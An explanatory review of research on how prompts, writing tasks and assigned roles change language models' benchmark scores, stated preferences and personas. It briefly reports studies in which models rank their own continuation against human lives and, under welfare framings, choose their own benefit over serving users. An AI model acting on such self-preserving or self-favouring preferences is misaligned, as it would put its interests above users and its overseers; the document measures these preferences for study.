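GPT-5, acting as a judge, compared 2,400 altered questions with their originals and found that only five had lost crucial information. Three human experts checked a smaller sample, and the judge agreed with them 94 percent of the time. However, the judges saw both versions side by side, which makes a garbled question easier to understand than it would be alone. The default typo setting also gives each word a 50 percent chance of being misspelled, far more than most users produce. No one measured how much accuracy people would lose on the altered questions.

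The definition is hardest to apply to programming tasks. On HumanEval, a test of writing code, word-level changes lowered Qwen 3 32B's score from 37 percent to 1 percent. The models copied the broken words into their programs, which then failed to run. Spelling is part of the meaning of code, so a model that reproduces a split variable name may be following its prompt too faithfully.

Romanou and colleagues also applied format changes in pairs to Qwen 3 8B on MMLU. Some pairs lowered the score by up to about 45 points, far more than either change alone. The order of the two changes affected the result, and the second change rarely reversed the drop caused by the first.

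Writing out the reasoning before answering, known as chain-of-thought, helped only a little. With Claude Opus 4.5 and the most harmful word-level changes, it reduced the average loss from 2.79 to 2.38 points, a gain that is statistically significant but would be hard to notice in use. The changes also lowered the quality of the written reasoning by two or three points out of 100, as judged by GPT-5, and better reasoning was associated with more correct answers. This fits the team's suggestion that reasoning protects a model only when the changes leave the reasoning intact.

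### The brittleness score

To compare models, Romanou and colleagues also calculate a brittleness score, the share of the variance in right and wrong answers that occurs within questions when their form changes. Let pᵢ be the share of variants under which the model answers question i correctly, and let p̄ be the average of pᵢ over all the questions. Each answer counts as 1 or 0, so the total variance is p̄(1 − p̄), or p̄ − p̄². Adding and subtracting the average of pᵢ² splits this into two parts:

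p̄ − p̄² = [average of pᵢ² − p̄²] + [p̄ − average of pᵢ²]

The first bracket is the variance of pᵢ across questions, which is large when some questions are consistently easy and others consistently hard. The second bracket is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the variance within a question when only the prompt changes. The brittleness score is the second bracket divided by the total.

Suppose a benchmark has two questions, and a model answers the first correctly under 10 of 10 variants and the second under 5 of 10. Then p̄ is 0.75 and the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. Each pᵢ lies 0.25 from the average, so the item part is 0.25² = 0.0625. The prompt part is the average of the two questions' variances across variants, 0 and 0.25, which is 0.125. The brittleness score is 0.125 / 0.1875, or 67 percent.

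Romanou and colleagues report scores of around half for most of the open models and above a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They combine the benchmarks by adding up the two kinds of variance before dividing.

These shares call for caution because they may include random variation in the model's replies. Suppose the model answers the second question by tossing a coin, whatever the wording. It will be right under about 5 of 10 variants and have a score of about 67 percent, though the wording had no effect. Only repeated replies to the same variant could distinguish this from a real effect of wording, and the team took one reply per variant. They ran Claude at temperature 0 to limit the noise and describe the prompt part as an upper bound. The noise may well be substantial, since in Wang's comparisons of pairs of models on the same questions, the noise in the models' predictions was typically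 larger than the noise from the choice of questions.

The score also depends heavily on the mix of easy and hard questions. Suppose that, out of ten questions, a model gets one right under only half of its variants and always gets the other nine right. The prompt part is 0.025 of a total of 0.0475, or 53 percent. If the model instead always gets five right and four wrong, the prompt part is still 0.025, but the total rises to 0.2475 and the score falls to 10 percent, even though the model is equally sensitive in both cases.

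Romanou and colleagues use this effect, saturation, to explain why more than half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA comes from the prompt. They think many models have learned what those tests cover, so only robustness distinguishes them. This is plausible for MMLU. GPQA is much harder, and a model that guesses on most of the questions would also get a large share of its variance from the prompt, because its right answers would be scattered across the variants.

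### When the order of models changes

A brittleness score describes one model's norm of reaction, so it can't show an interaction, which requires comparing models. If typos lowered every model's score by exactly five points, every model would be brittle, but their curves would be parallel. Unequal losses, such as those from padding, are evidence of an interaction on the percentage-point scale. A change in the models' ranking is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the scale.

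Romanou and colleagues ranked the six open models on each benchmark before and after each change. A single change altered the ranking in 63 percent of cases. They measured how much the rankings changed with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely. With six models, swapping two adjacent models lowers it to 0.94, and dropping the top model to fourth place lowers it to 0.66. Extra spaces around punctuation gave an average of 0.91, equivalent to little more than one adjacent swap per benchmark. Padding with quotation marks gave 0.67 and padding with line breaks 0.63. The 63 percent includes many small swaps between nearly level models, some probably due to chance, as well as some large reversals.

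One of the clearest reversals is on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With the original prompts, Qwen 3 32B solved 65 percent and Llama 3.3 70B solved 54 percent. With augmented prompts, Qwen fell to 54 percent and Llama rose to 66 percent. This is a crossover interaction, like the one between the two breeds of cattle.

### Scoring that punishes the format

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers grade answers. A new prompt often changes how a model words its answer, and a program that looks for an exact string will mark a correct answer wrong if the wording differs. Another common method compares the probabilities the model gives to each option without asking for a reply, but these probabilities also vary with how the options look.

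Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 versions of the prompts. They graded the answers with traditional methods where they could, and again with a second language model that judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. On ARC, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25 to 90 percent across the 12 prompts under the traditional method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the language model's grades, the standard deviation was half a point. The average correlation between the rankings of four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On a set of mathematics problems, where the traditional program could recognise equivalent expressions, both methods gave a correlation of 0.96.

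This is a serious objection to the older results. FormatSpread's main figures come from comparing option probabilities, and Sclar and colleagues found even larger spreads when they matched the text of the answers. Averaging over more prompts won't fix this kind of grading error. In Messing's model, the scoring method is a fixed effect, and its contribution shrinks only when researchers average over several methods.

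The objection is weaker against Brittlebench. Hua and colleagues' 12 prompts were all fluent paraphrases by GPT-4o, and Romanou and colleagues also found little effect from paraphrase. The large losses came from typos and padding, which Hua and colleagues did not test. Some of those losses could still be due to grading. Romanou and colleagues told the models to put the answer letter inside a tag and extracted only that, so a right answer outside the tag presumably counted as wrong. Their analysis of written-out reasoning excluded any question whose answer they could not extract. In that analysis, Claude Opus 4.5 got 92 percent of the unaltered questions right without reasoning, compared with an average of 79 percent in the main results. The two analyses may also weight the benchmarks differently, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from answers that could not be extracted.

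Hua and colleagues' human check also weakens their conclusion. People graded one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, under all 12 prompts. For 73 percent of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong. The researchers take this as a sign that the prompt has minimal impact, but for about a quarter of the questions, the model was right under some prompts and wrong under others. On GPQA the figure was 48 percent. Flips in opposite directions can cancel out in the average, as they did with the polite and commanding prompts that Meincke and colleagues tested.

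Right-or-wrong grading can also hide sensitivity. If a typo moves a model from one wrong answer to another, or makes it much less sure of a right one, the brittleness score does not change. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) proposes a finer measure that compares the strongest interactions (here, combinations of input words) in a model's processing before and after a small edit to the prompt. Across 50 open models, the measure agreed well with how consistent the models' answers were, and it could also detect changes that left the answer the same.

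### The prompt's share beside other sources

How much the prompt matters compared with the choice of model depends on what researchers measure. In Haase and colleagues' creativity task, the prompt accounted for 36 percent of the variance in how original the ideas were, the model for 41 percent and sampling noise for 11 percent. For the number of ideas in the same replies, the prompt accounted for 4 percent of the variance, the model for 51 percent and noise for 34 percent.

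Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, found an even smaller share for the prompt. They had 16 language models rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons on seven aspects of teaching, using several prompting strategies. They compared each rating with how much the teacher's pupils had learned over the year and split up the variance of the squared errors. The prompt accounted for 2 percent, the model for 7 percent and the combination of model and prompt for another 2 percent. They conclude that trying other prompts or models is unlikely to bring a reliable improvement.

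The same analysis attributes 14 percent of the variance to the three-way combination of model, prompt and transcript. So the prompt mattered, but which prompt worked better depended on the model and the lesson, and the average over all lessons hid most of this. The estimate of 2 percent is very uncertain, with an interval from 0 to 58 percent.

These percentages are not comparable to a brittleness score. Hardy and Kim broke down errors relative to a noisy measure of pupils' progress, rather than right and wrong answers to fixed questions. Their prompts also used different strategies, including chain-of-thought, which changes the amount of reasoning and would not count as just a variant under Messing's conditions.

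### An irrelevant sentence before the question

In ordinary use, a question often comes after other text. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) put a single sentence before a fixed question. The models had to choose a masculine or feminine pronoun for the blank in sentences such as "The mechanic called to inform the customer that BLANK had completed the repair." The blank refers to the mechanic, whose gender is unknown. In the added sentence, the mechanic told the customer that "his" or "her" car would be ready in the morning. That pronoun refers to the customer and gives no information about the mechanic's gender.

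When an added sentence referred to a customer with a gendered pronoun, all five open models in the study tended to repeat that gender, and feminine pronouns had a stronger effect than masculine ones. In four of the five, unrelated sentences with no pronouns had a smaller effect. Without the added sentence, the choices of four models correlated with how feminine people consider each role, but adding it weakened the correlation and in most cases removed it. A test for gender stereotypes that uses isolated sentences would therefore have found a bias that one more sentence could largely override.

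A model that simply repeated the last pronoun would shift all its answers in the same direction. Kumar and colleagues used a method called Contextuality-by-Default, which allows for such shifts and then checks whether any dependence on the earlier pronoun remains. Some dependence remained in 19 percent of the sentence pairs for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B and in up to 52 percent for Microsoft's Phi-4. The researchers conclude that in these cases the model constructs the bias anew in each setting, rather than having a stable bias that the context shifts.

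That conclusion needs some caution. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, more than a quarter of the pairs showed this leftover dependence when the prompt listed the masculine pronoun first, but only 3 percent did when the feminine one came first. The study also doesn't compare the models with people, who may also be more likely to write "she" just after reading "her". Since the mechanic's gender is unknown, neither pronoun is wrong, and the model's choice between them is probably easier to sway than an answer it knows. The experiment is good evidence that bias scores from isolated sentences do not carry over to sentences in a paragraph, but much weaker evidence about how an irrelevant sentence affects a model's answer to a question with a right answer.

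## Values and preferences across writing tasks

Context easily changes how a model interprets an ambiguous pronoun, but its choices between weightier things, such as a human life and a sum of money, might be steadier. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Utility Engineering* that they are. They report that large language models have coherent systems of values, that this coherence grows with model size, and that the values persist when questions are reworded. If so, a model's values depend mostly on its weights, and a researcher can measure them in one context and rely on the results in others.

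### Utilities from forced choices

Mazeika and colleagues used 500 short descriptions of events, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed a model two at a time as options A and B, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only a letter as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times at ordinary temperature and also swapped the options. In these experiments, "prefer" need only mean that the model chooses one option more often than the other.

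Thurstone's model, which the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927, turns such choices into a scale. It gives each outcome x a mean utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x). Whenever x comes up, its utility at that moment is a random draw from a bell curve with that mean and spread, and the outcome with the higher draw wins:

P(x beats y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both have a spread of 1, x is chosen over y 76 percent of the time. If both spreads are 0.5, that rises to 92 percent. Software searches for the means and spreads that best reproduce the observed choices. Adding the same number to every mean changes none of the predictions, so the scale has no natural zero.

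A model's choices need not fit any such scale. If it chose x over y, y over z and z over x, no assignment of means could reproduce its choices well. In the largest of the 23 models, such cycles had a probability below 1 percent. The fitted utilities also predicted choices left out of the fit, more accurately for larger models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, and predicted 94 percent of the held-out choices. This part of the claim looks well supported.

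The most widely noticed results were exchange rates between goods, such as lives saved in different countries. For each good, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utility of a quantity N as U(N) = a ln N + b, then found the quantities of two goods that gave equal utility. By this method, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it may deny any such preference when asked outright.

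To check whether these utilities depended on the prompt, they translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, rephrased the question, relabelled the options and placed the question after long, unrelated software logs. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities correlated strongly across all of these versions. However, when a model answered as Bernie Sanders and as Donald Trump, the two sets of utilities had a correlation of only 0.13. The prompt changes also didn't include context relevant to the question or a request to write something for a reader.

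### The same choices inside a writing task

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, varied the task instead of the wording. They collected over 1.2 million choices from five models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, a 30B Qwen 3 model, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each question appeared in five contexts. Four set a writing task (a news article, Reddit post, school essay or vlog script) with a line at the top, such as "You are writing a reddit post", and another after the options. The fifth, called neutral, contained only the question. The model could reason for up to 768 tokens within the task before choosing.

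The first experiment used questions about which of two countries has better vibes, more beautiful people, cooler people, a more interesting culture, more democracy or a higher life expectancy, and covered all 105 pairs of 15 countries. Kerche, Zook and Graham had audited GPT-4o mini with similar questions and concluded that it consistently favours rich, Western places.

For every trait and every pair of contexts, Trhlik and colleagues tested whether the choices differed by more than chance. On Llama 3.3 70B, they also compared two paraphrases of the prompt, and compared ordinary temperature with five lower settings. The last column gives the number of positive tests expected by chance at the 5 percent threshold.

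| What changed | Tests | Significant | Share | Expected from chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing task | 60 | 22 | 37% | 3 |
| Paraphrase | 30 | 3 | 10% | 1.5 |
| Temperature | 150 | 8 | 5% | 7.5 |

The percentages are shares of tests, not of individual choices that changed. The result for temperature is what we would expect if temperature had no effect, and the result for paraphrase is only slightly higher, so the experiment supports Mazeika and colleagues on rewording. The effect of the writing task is well beyond chance, and it reappeared when the researchers used the paraphrased prompts throughout, with 31 of 60 tests significant.

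On average, a paraphrase moved a country 0.36 places in a ranking of 15, while a change of writing task moved it 1.03 places on the four subjective traits. The gap between the average ranks of the seven Global North countries and the eight Global South countries would be 7.5 if every Northern country ranked above every Southern country. For Llama 3.3 70B, the gap on democracy and life expectancy was 7.5 in all five contexts. On the subjective traits, it was 2.7 in the neutral context and 0.7 in the vlog. The paraphrase changed it by at most about 0.3.

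### A stable order with unstable neighbours

In the second experiment, Trhlik and colleagues applied Thurstone's model to 50 outcomes in six domains: money, human lives by region, animals, the power of AI systems, the language model's own continuation, and world events. They had each language model compare every pair 20 times in each context, and fitted a separate set of utilities for each context.

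The overall order of the outcomes was similar across contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between two contexts. Yet 60.8 percent of the outcomes changed rank by a statistically significant amount between at least one pair of contexts, from 44 percent for Llama 3.1 8B to 70 percent for Qwen and Claude. There were ten pairs of contexts, so each outcome had ten chances to show a significant change. For any single pair, 21.9 percent of the outcomes moved significantly, after a correction for the number of tests.

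An outcome moved an average of 2.5 places out of 50 between two contexts, which is small enough to leave the correlation high. The list runs from nuclear war to a cure for Alzheimer's disease, and no writing task is likely to reverse those two. Each pair of distant outcomes that keeps its order raises the correlation. The 14 outcomes about human life, such as one death averted in Europe or in South Asia, are close together, so small shifts reorder them. Among these outcomes, the correlation between the two most different contexts averaged 0.71 over the five models and was 0.42 for Qwen.

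The same problem weakens the robustness checks in *Utility Engineering*. They also correlated whole lists of utilities, so the correlations could be high even if outcomes with similar utilities switched order. The exchange rates between lives in different countries depend on those small differences in utility.

One of the reorderings is relevant to AI safety. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes ranked preventing an AI system from copying and modifying itself above averting one death. It did so for six of the seven regions in the school essay, two in the vlog, and none in the other three contexts. Trhlik and colleagues also conclude that the instability is concentrated in human life and self-preservation, the domains behind the most alarming claims about model values. Their figures support this for human life but hardly for self-preservation, where 22 percent of the tests were significant, the same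 as the average for all domains. The self-preservation domain has only four outcomes, so moving one outcome past two others can lower the correlation from 1 to 0.4, the lowest value in their results.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context in both experiments, and Llama 3.1 8B was the least sensitive. Larger models may therefore have utilities that are more coherent within each context and differ more between contexts, but five models are too few to establish a trend.

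### The neutral prompt as a context

The data do not support treating the neutral prompt as a measurement of the model itself and the other four as disturbances. If neutral were an undisturbed baseline, the other contexts should scatter around it, but it was the second most divergent context after Reddit. Outcomes moved by an average of 2.7 places between neutral and another context, compared with about 2.3 for news, school and vlog. In the country experiment, all five models leaned further towards the Global North under the neutral prompt than they did on average.

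The models' reasoning under the neutral prompt was formal, close to their reasoning for the news article, and had the most hedging of any context, with words such as "perhaps" and "seems". A bare question with two lettered options looks like a survey or an exam, and the models probably learned how to answer one from many such texts. A model always chooses in some context, as a plant always grows in some environment, so each model's norm of reaction includes a value for the neutral prompt but no value that is independent of the prompt.

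*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found a similar effect in shopping decisions. Its prompts offered a premium product and described the purchase either as a pleasure, such as a special treat, or as a practical matter. Compared with no cue, every model chose premium more often with the pleasure cues and less often with the practical ones. On average, the models chose premium more than twice as often with pleasure cues as with practical ones. Most of this gap came from the practical cues, because the models already leaned towards premium without a cue. A study that used only the cue-free prompt would have reported a general preference for premium goods.

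### How far the exchange rates moved

Trhlik and colleagues also report that exchange rates between outcomes shifted across five contexts by a median factor of 2.47. They set the utility of "no change" to zero in every context and calculated the exchange rate between two outcomes as the utility of A divided by the utility of B. For each pair, they then divided the largest of the five rates by the smallest. The median factor across pairs ranged from 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B to 3.68 for Claude, and 2.47 is the average over the models.

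A ratio becomes unstable when its denominator is near zero. Suppose outcome A has a utility of 2 in two contexts, while outcome B, such as receiving one dollar, has a utility of 0.1 in one and 0.2 in the other. The ratio falls from 20 to 10, but with spreads of 1, the chance that the model prefers B to no change rises only from 53 to 56 percent. This instability probably explains the extreme cases, such as the 5 percent of outcome pairs whose ratio shifted by a factor of more than 155 in Mistral Small 4. Because the ratio ignores signs, it can also hide a change from slightly good to slightly bad.

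Comparing the largest and smallest of five values exaggerates the difference too. If the true ratio were the same everywhere and each estimate had a random error of about 20 percent, the largest would still average about 1.6 times the smallest. The paper also gives the average factor between two contexts, 1.55, which is a better measure of how much a change of task matters.

Noise is unlikely to explain all of the variation between contexts, since each outcome appears in 980 choices per context. When the researchers divided by the utility of receiving a million dollars, which is presumably well above or below zero, the ratios for human lives still varied by a factor of 1.84 at the extremes and 1.36 between two contexts on average. However, they ran the paraphrase and temperature comparisons on the country questions, so the exchange rates have no similar baseline. The factor for Qwen also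 fell from 2.33 or 2.47 (the paper gives both) to 1.36 when the model had to answer without reasoning.

The ratio also differs from the exchange rate that Mazeika and colleagues calculated, which is the number of units of one good that have the same utility as one unit of another. Under their curve, this number is N = exp((b′ − b)/a), where b′ belongs to the other good. Moving the zero point does not change it, so their rates avoid the division problem. But the rates depend exponentially on differences in utility. With a = 0.3, a utility gap of 0.7 gives an exchange rate of about 10 to 1, and half that gap gives about 3 to 1. Trhlik and colleagues treat their ratio as a price when they write that the money value of a life can nearly double between contexts. If utility rises with the logarithm of money, doubling the utility corresponds to far more than doubling the money. The rates that Mazeika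 and colleagues published could be more fragile than a factor of 2.47 suggests, but this experiment cannot show that for human lives, because it used only one quantity of each.

### Choosing for a reader

A model that picks a country for a Reddit post may be picking the one that makes the better post. The choice then wouldn't show the model's own preference, just as a ghostwriter's column praising Brazil doesn't show where the ghostwriter would like to live. The model's values could be the same in every context while its predictions about the reader change.

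Several details fit this explanation. Under the Reddit prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked owing money higher than in other contexts and was relatively favourable to a housing market crash. The model more likely took these positions because perverse opinions make lively posts than because the prompt made it prefer debt. In the news article, the models named a winner about halfway through their reasoning, earlier than in any other context, which fits the journalistic convention of putting the result first. Trhlik and colleagues distinguish their contexts from explicitly assigned roles, the subject of the next section, arguing that a writing task does not change who the model should act as. But they also note that the vlog makes the model speak as the user who will deliver the script. The vlog moved the country rankings further towards the Global South than any other context did.

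One result counts partly against the explanation. When Llama 3.3 70B had to name its chosen country at once, without reasoning or drafting a post, 41 of the 60 tests were significant, compared with 22 before. So the effect does not require the model to write anything before choosing. The shifts were smaller, though, with the gap between North and South on the subjective traits falling by 1.0 places between neutral and vlog, instead of 2.0. More tests can be significant with smaller shifts because the answers were more consistent, which makes small differences easier to detect. The prompt still announced a Reddit post or a vlog, so the model could still have chosen a country to suit one.

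Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate a change in a model's preferences from a change in what it infers about the user's expectations. They argue that the context-dependence is real whatever its cause. That holds for a newspaper that uses a model to draft articles, since the articles will favour certain countries either way, but it does not settle whether the model has one set of values. An experimenter could ask for the post and then ask separately for the model's own choice, but the second question would also be a context. Inferences about the user could also explain the results in *Utility Engineering*. If a model chooses for its reader in a Reddit post, it may choose for the survey's writer when it answers A or B.

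Mazeika and colleagues can still claim that a large model's choices within one context are coherent, that paraphrasing the question hardly changes them, and that the broad order of outcomes carries over to quite different tasks. But their results don't establish that a figure such as ten American lives for one Japanese life is a fixed property of GPT-4o, because they measured it with a bare question, and rankings of lives by region were among the least stable in the five models that Trhlik and colleagues tested. Trhlik and colleagues have good evidence that fine-grained rankings depend on both the model and the context, but much weaker evidence for their suggestion that different contexts activate separate systems of judgement in the weights. A later section considers whether preferences that hold only in a particular context count as dispositions.

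### Emotion and personality in free text

In an exploratory test, Trhlik and colleagues had nine models write freely, which is closer to how most people use a model for writing than choosing between A and B. The models wrote on 100 topics, from classical music to law, in the same five contexts, producing 2,500 texts each. Automatic classifiers scored each text for 11 traits: six emotions, such as joy and fear, and the five standard dimensions of personality. The researchers then subtracted the scores of a reference text that another model had written on the same topic.

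This is a crossed design, so the variance formula from genetics applies. The model accounted for 40 percent of the variance among the average scores, the context for 40 percent and their interaction for 19.8 percent. These shares varied greatly between traits. For fear, context accounted for 72 percent and the model for 9 percent, while for anger the interaction accounted for 41 percent. No single ranking of the nine models held in every context, and each model changed rank reliably between contexts on at least one trait.

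The differences were small, which the shares of variance don't show. The median difference from the reference text was 0.3 percentage points and the largest was 8. In 28 percent of the combinations of model, context and trait, the score was statistically indistinguishable from the reference. The nine models scored so close together that tiny changes are enough to reorder them. An interaction that accounts for a fifth of the variance is sizeable by the standards of genetics, but here the total variance is very small. Trhlik and colleagues also interpret the result as a sign that rankings of models by personality are noisy.

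### Who asks, and how

Developers have found similar effects in their own models. For its April 2026 system card (a report on a model's tests) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic offered the model pairs of tasks from a set of 3,600, asked it to complete the one it preferred, and ranked the tasks by its choices. It then varied the prompt, for example by rephrasing it casually, adding that other AI agents would do the leftover tasks, or asking which task seemed most enjoyable. The rankings correlated with one another at between 0.73 and 0.89. When the prompt asked for the most helpful task, the resulting ranking correlated with the preference ranking at only 0.48. This lower correlation does not indicate instability, because a person would also rank chores differently by usefulness and by enjoyment.

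In a second test, models chose between two situations. In one, Anthropic would make a change for the model's benefit that Mythos Preview had suggested, such as a way to form lasting relationships. In the other, the model would provide a minor service, such as saving a user a few hours. The table gives the percentage of choices for the model's own benefit.

| Prompt | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 |
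|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 59 | 47 | 40 |
| The question comes from Anthropic's model welfare team | 83 | 80 | 45 |
| A note says training may lead models to undervalue their own welfare | 91 | 90 | 57 |

(For Mythos Preview, one passage of the system card swaps the 83 and the 91. The order of the two figures here matches another passage and the pattern of the other two models.) The models rank in the same order in every row, so there is no crossover, but there is still an interaction that a change of scale does not remove. Between the first two rows, the odds of choosing the model's own benefit grow by a factor of about 4.5 for Opus 4.6 but only 1.2 for Sonnet 4.6. The two models are 7 points apart under the plain question and 35 points apart under the welfare team's question.

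Rewording the questions had much less effect than changing who asked them. Anthropic asked each question 30 times with different wordings and orders of the options, and Mythos Preview's answers differed from its majority answer only 8 percent of the time. The choice offered also mattered a great deal. When the alternative was to avoid a minor harm, such as an insult to someone, the model chose its own benefit only 12 percent of the time. According to the commentary *fable and mythos model welfare*, the later Mythos 5 gave answers in welfare interviews that were reasonably consistent across framings, though less so than Claude Opus 4.8's.

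The system card also includes a finding by Eleos AI Research, an outside group, that is relevant to all experiments of this kind. Mythos Preview was largely consistent in its reports of which tasks it preferred, but among harmless tasks, these reports only weakly predicted which ones it chose. It tended to say it preferred creative and complex tasks but did not choose them over concrete and simple ones.

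*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* also reports a mismatch between its well-fitting utilities and the models' behaviour. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences from their answers to direct questions and used them to predict the final round of several games, where no later moves could complicate the choice. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model would take for itself. Direct questions and games with payoffs are also different contexts, and utilities that fit a model's answers to questions may not predict its moves in a game.

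## Assigned roles, conversation history and the default character

A writing task specifies what a model should produce but not who it should be. Other prompts assign a role, with a line such as "You are an economist", and a long conversation can have a similar effect without anyone asking for it. Roles can change a model's answers far more than a writing task does, as when Mazeika and colleagues had a model make choices as Bernie Sanders and then as Donald Trump.

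### Many characters in one set of weights

Developers train a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text by many kinds of people. To continue a pirate's speech or a doctor's letter, it has to predict what the pirate or doctor would say or write next. In post-training, developers use sample conversations, human ratings and written principles to teach the model one character, the helpful Assistant. This default character answers when the prompt sets no other role.

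On this reading, the weights encode many characters after pretraining, post-training favours one of them, and the context determines which one the model plays. Murray Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2023 that role-play is a useful way to think about language models, and Anthropic set out its own version, the persona selection model, in 2026. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same idea and examines how reliably a model stays in character as the Assistant.

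The reading amounts to a weighted average. Let k stand for a character, w(k | θ, c) for the probability that the model speaks as k in context c, and b(k) for that character's expected score on some behaviour:

b(θ, c) = Σ w(k | θ, c) · b(k), summed over all characters k

Suppose the Assistant gives reckless medical advice in 1 percent of its replies and another character does so in 40 percent. If the context makes the Assistant 95 percent likely, the model gives reckless advice about 3 percent of the time. If the Assistant's probability falls to 60 percent, the rate rises to about 17 percent, although neither character has changed.

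The formula alone proves nothing, because with enough characters it could reproduce any behaviour. The reading is substantive only if the characters are recognisable inside the model and existed before post-training. Lu and colleagues set out to test both conditions. A later section discusses whether the weights or the character should count as having the disposition.

### What a role does to accuracy and bias

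Telling a model that it is a chemist adds no information about chemistry to the prompt. If the role instead changes which character the model plays, an expert role should raise accuracy only if the default character was not already answering as an expert would. Romanou and colleagues' results loosely fit this expectation. They tested a group of prompt changes that included adding a persona, and it reduced most models' accuracy only slightly. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell much more, but the emotional appeals or explanatory rephrasings in the same group may have caused that, so these tests are only weak evidence about roles themselves.

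Roles have clearer effects on how models treat one another. *From Single to Societal* (2025) gave social personas to language-model agents working in groups. The agents placed less trust in personas from historically advantaged groups, such as men and White people, and agents with those personas insisted less on their own views. Agents also conformed more readily to others who shared their persona. These effects held across several models, group sizes and numbers of rounds.

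The first result is the opposite of the prejudice one might expect a model to learn from human writing. Post-training to reduce bias may have overcorrected, though this is a guess. In such a group, each agent's role is also part of every other agent's context, so a label can change the replies of agents whose own instructions stay the same.

### Personality tests on models

Psychologists commonly describe personality by five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. To measure them, they use questionnaires on which people rate how well statements such as "Love to daydream" describe them. Researchers now give the same questionnaires to language models. Ratings run from 1 to 5, with the scale reversed for statements that indicate the opposite of the trait, and a trait's score is the average of its ratings.

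People's personality scores change little from one sitting to the next. In *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested people and language models repeatedly and found that the models' scores varied significantly more. The models' answers also shifted when the researchers reworded the items. Wang and colleagues therefore propose treating a model's personality as "input-driven and distributed", whereas psychologists treat human personality as fairly fixed.

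Comparing retests of people and models favours people, because someone who takes a questionnaire twice may remember the first answers and want to seem consistent. A model in a fresh conversation has no access to its earlier answers, so the variation in its answers to identical prompts is sampling noise.

Stability also varies widely between models. *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) used an attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) questionnaire scored from 0 to 36. With no role assigned, the standard deviation of scores over repeated conversations was 0.88 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 6.28 for DeepSeek V3.2.

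Their main experiment assigned personas with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms, or no persona. Seven models each received three versions of every persona prompt, which were a description in words, a set of ratings on seven-point scales, and a paraphrase. The researchers ran 50 fresh conversations for each combination of model and prompt, and a few failed, leaving 3,473. In each one, the model wrote a first-person account of a workday and filled in the questionnaire about itself. Three language models then rated the account without seeing the persona prompt. The table gives the average scores, with standard deviations in brackets.

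| Assigned level | Self-report | Observers' rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 (4.5) | 2.2 (1.8) |
| Low | 1.2 (1.5) | 0.4 (1.9) |
| Moderate | 18.5 (4.0) | 15.6 (3.8) |
| High | 29.0 (2.6) | 20.0 (2.7) |

Without a role, the models reported a moderate level of symptoms on questionnaires, but observers found hardly any in the models' written accounts. The questionnaires alone would have given a misleading picture of the default character. The observers' ratings look sound, since their averages closely matched those of five psychologists who rated 20 of the accounts.

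Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues attribute 92.3 percent of the variance in self-reports to the persona, 0.3 percent to the model and 0.5 percent to the prompt version. The persona's share is large partly because the researchers chose personas that span most of the scale. If they had chosen three personas near the middle, its share would have been much smaller, just as heritability falls when environments vary more.

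Their statistical model also has no term for an interaction between persona and model, so any such interaction ends up in the remaining 6.8 percent. The averages suggest there is one, because the gap between models changes with the persona. For the moderate persona, observers' scores averaged 10.0 for Claude and 18.6 for GPT 5.1, while for the low persona all the averages were close to zero.

The prompt version also interacted with the persona. The seven-point scales produced lower self-report scores than the verbal description for the moderate persona (15.1 against 21.1) but higher ones for the high persona (30.1 against 28.2). These opposite effects partly cancel when averaged, which helps explain the 0.5 percent. A six-point difference on a 36-point scale would still matter to a researcher simulating moderate symptoms.

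### Model Medicine and its survival game

In *Model Medicine*, Jeong (2026) takes the comparison with genetics further than most. Jeong compares the weights, called the Core, to DNA, and treats instructions, surroundings and hardware as a series of Shells around the Core. Jeong also reports what the paper calls a confirmed gene-environment interaction in language models.

The evidence comes from a simulation called Agora-12. Twelve agents start with 100 units of energy and have 50 turns to trade, speak, rest or move between a market, a plaza and alleys. An agent that runs out of energy dies. Jeong's team ran it with four models (EXAONE 3.5, Mistral 7B, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash) and prompts in English and Korean, for a total of 60 runs and 720 agents.

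An analysis of variance on survival rates gave an F of 9.20 for the model and 2.99 for the interaction between model and language. (F is the variation due to a factor divided by the variation expected from noise.) The interaction's p-value was 0.039, so an F at least this large would occur about one time in 25 if there were no interaction. Language alone had no significant effect.

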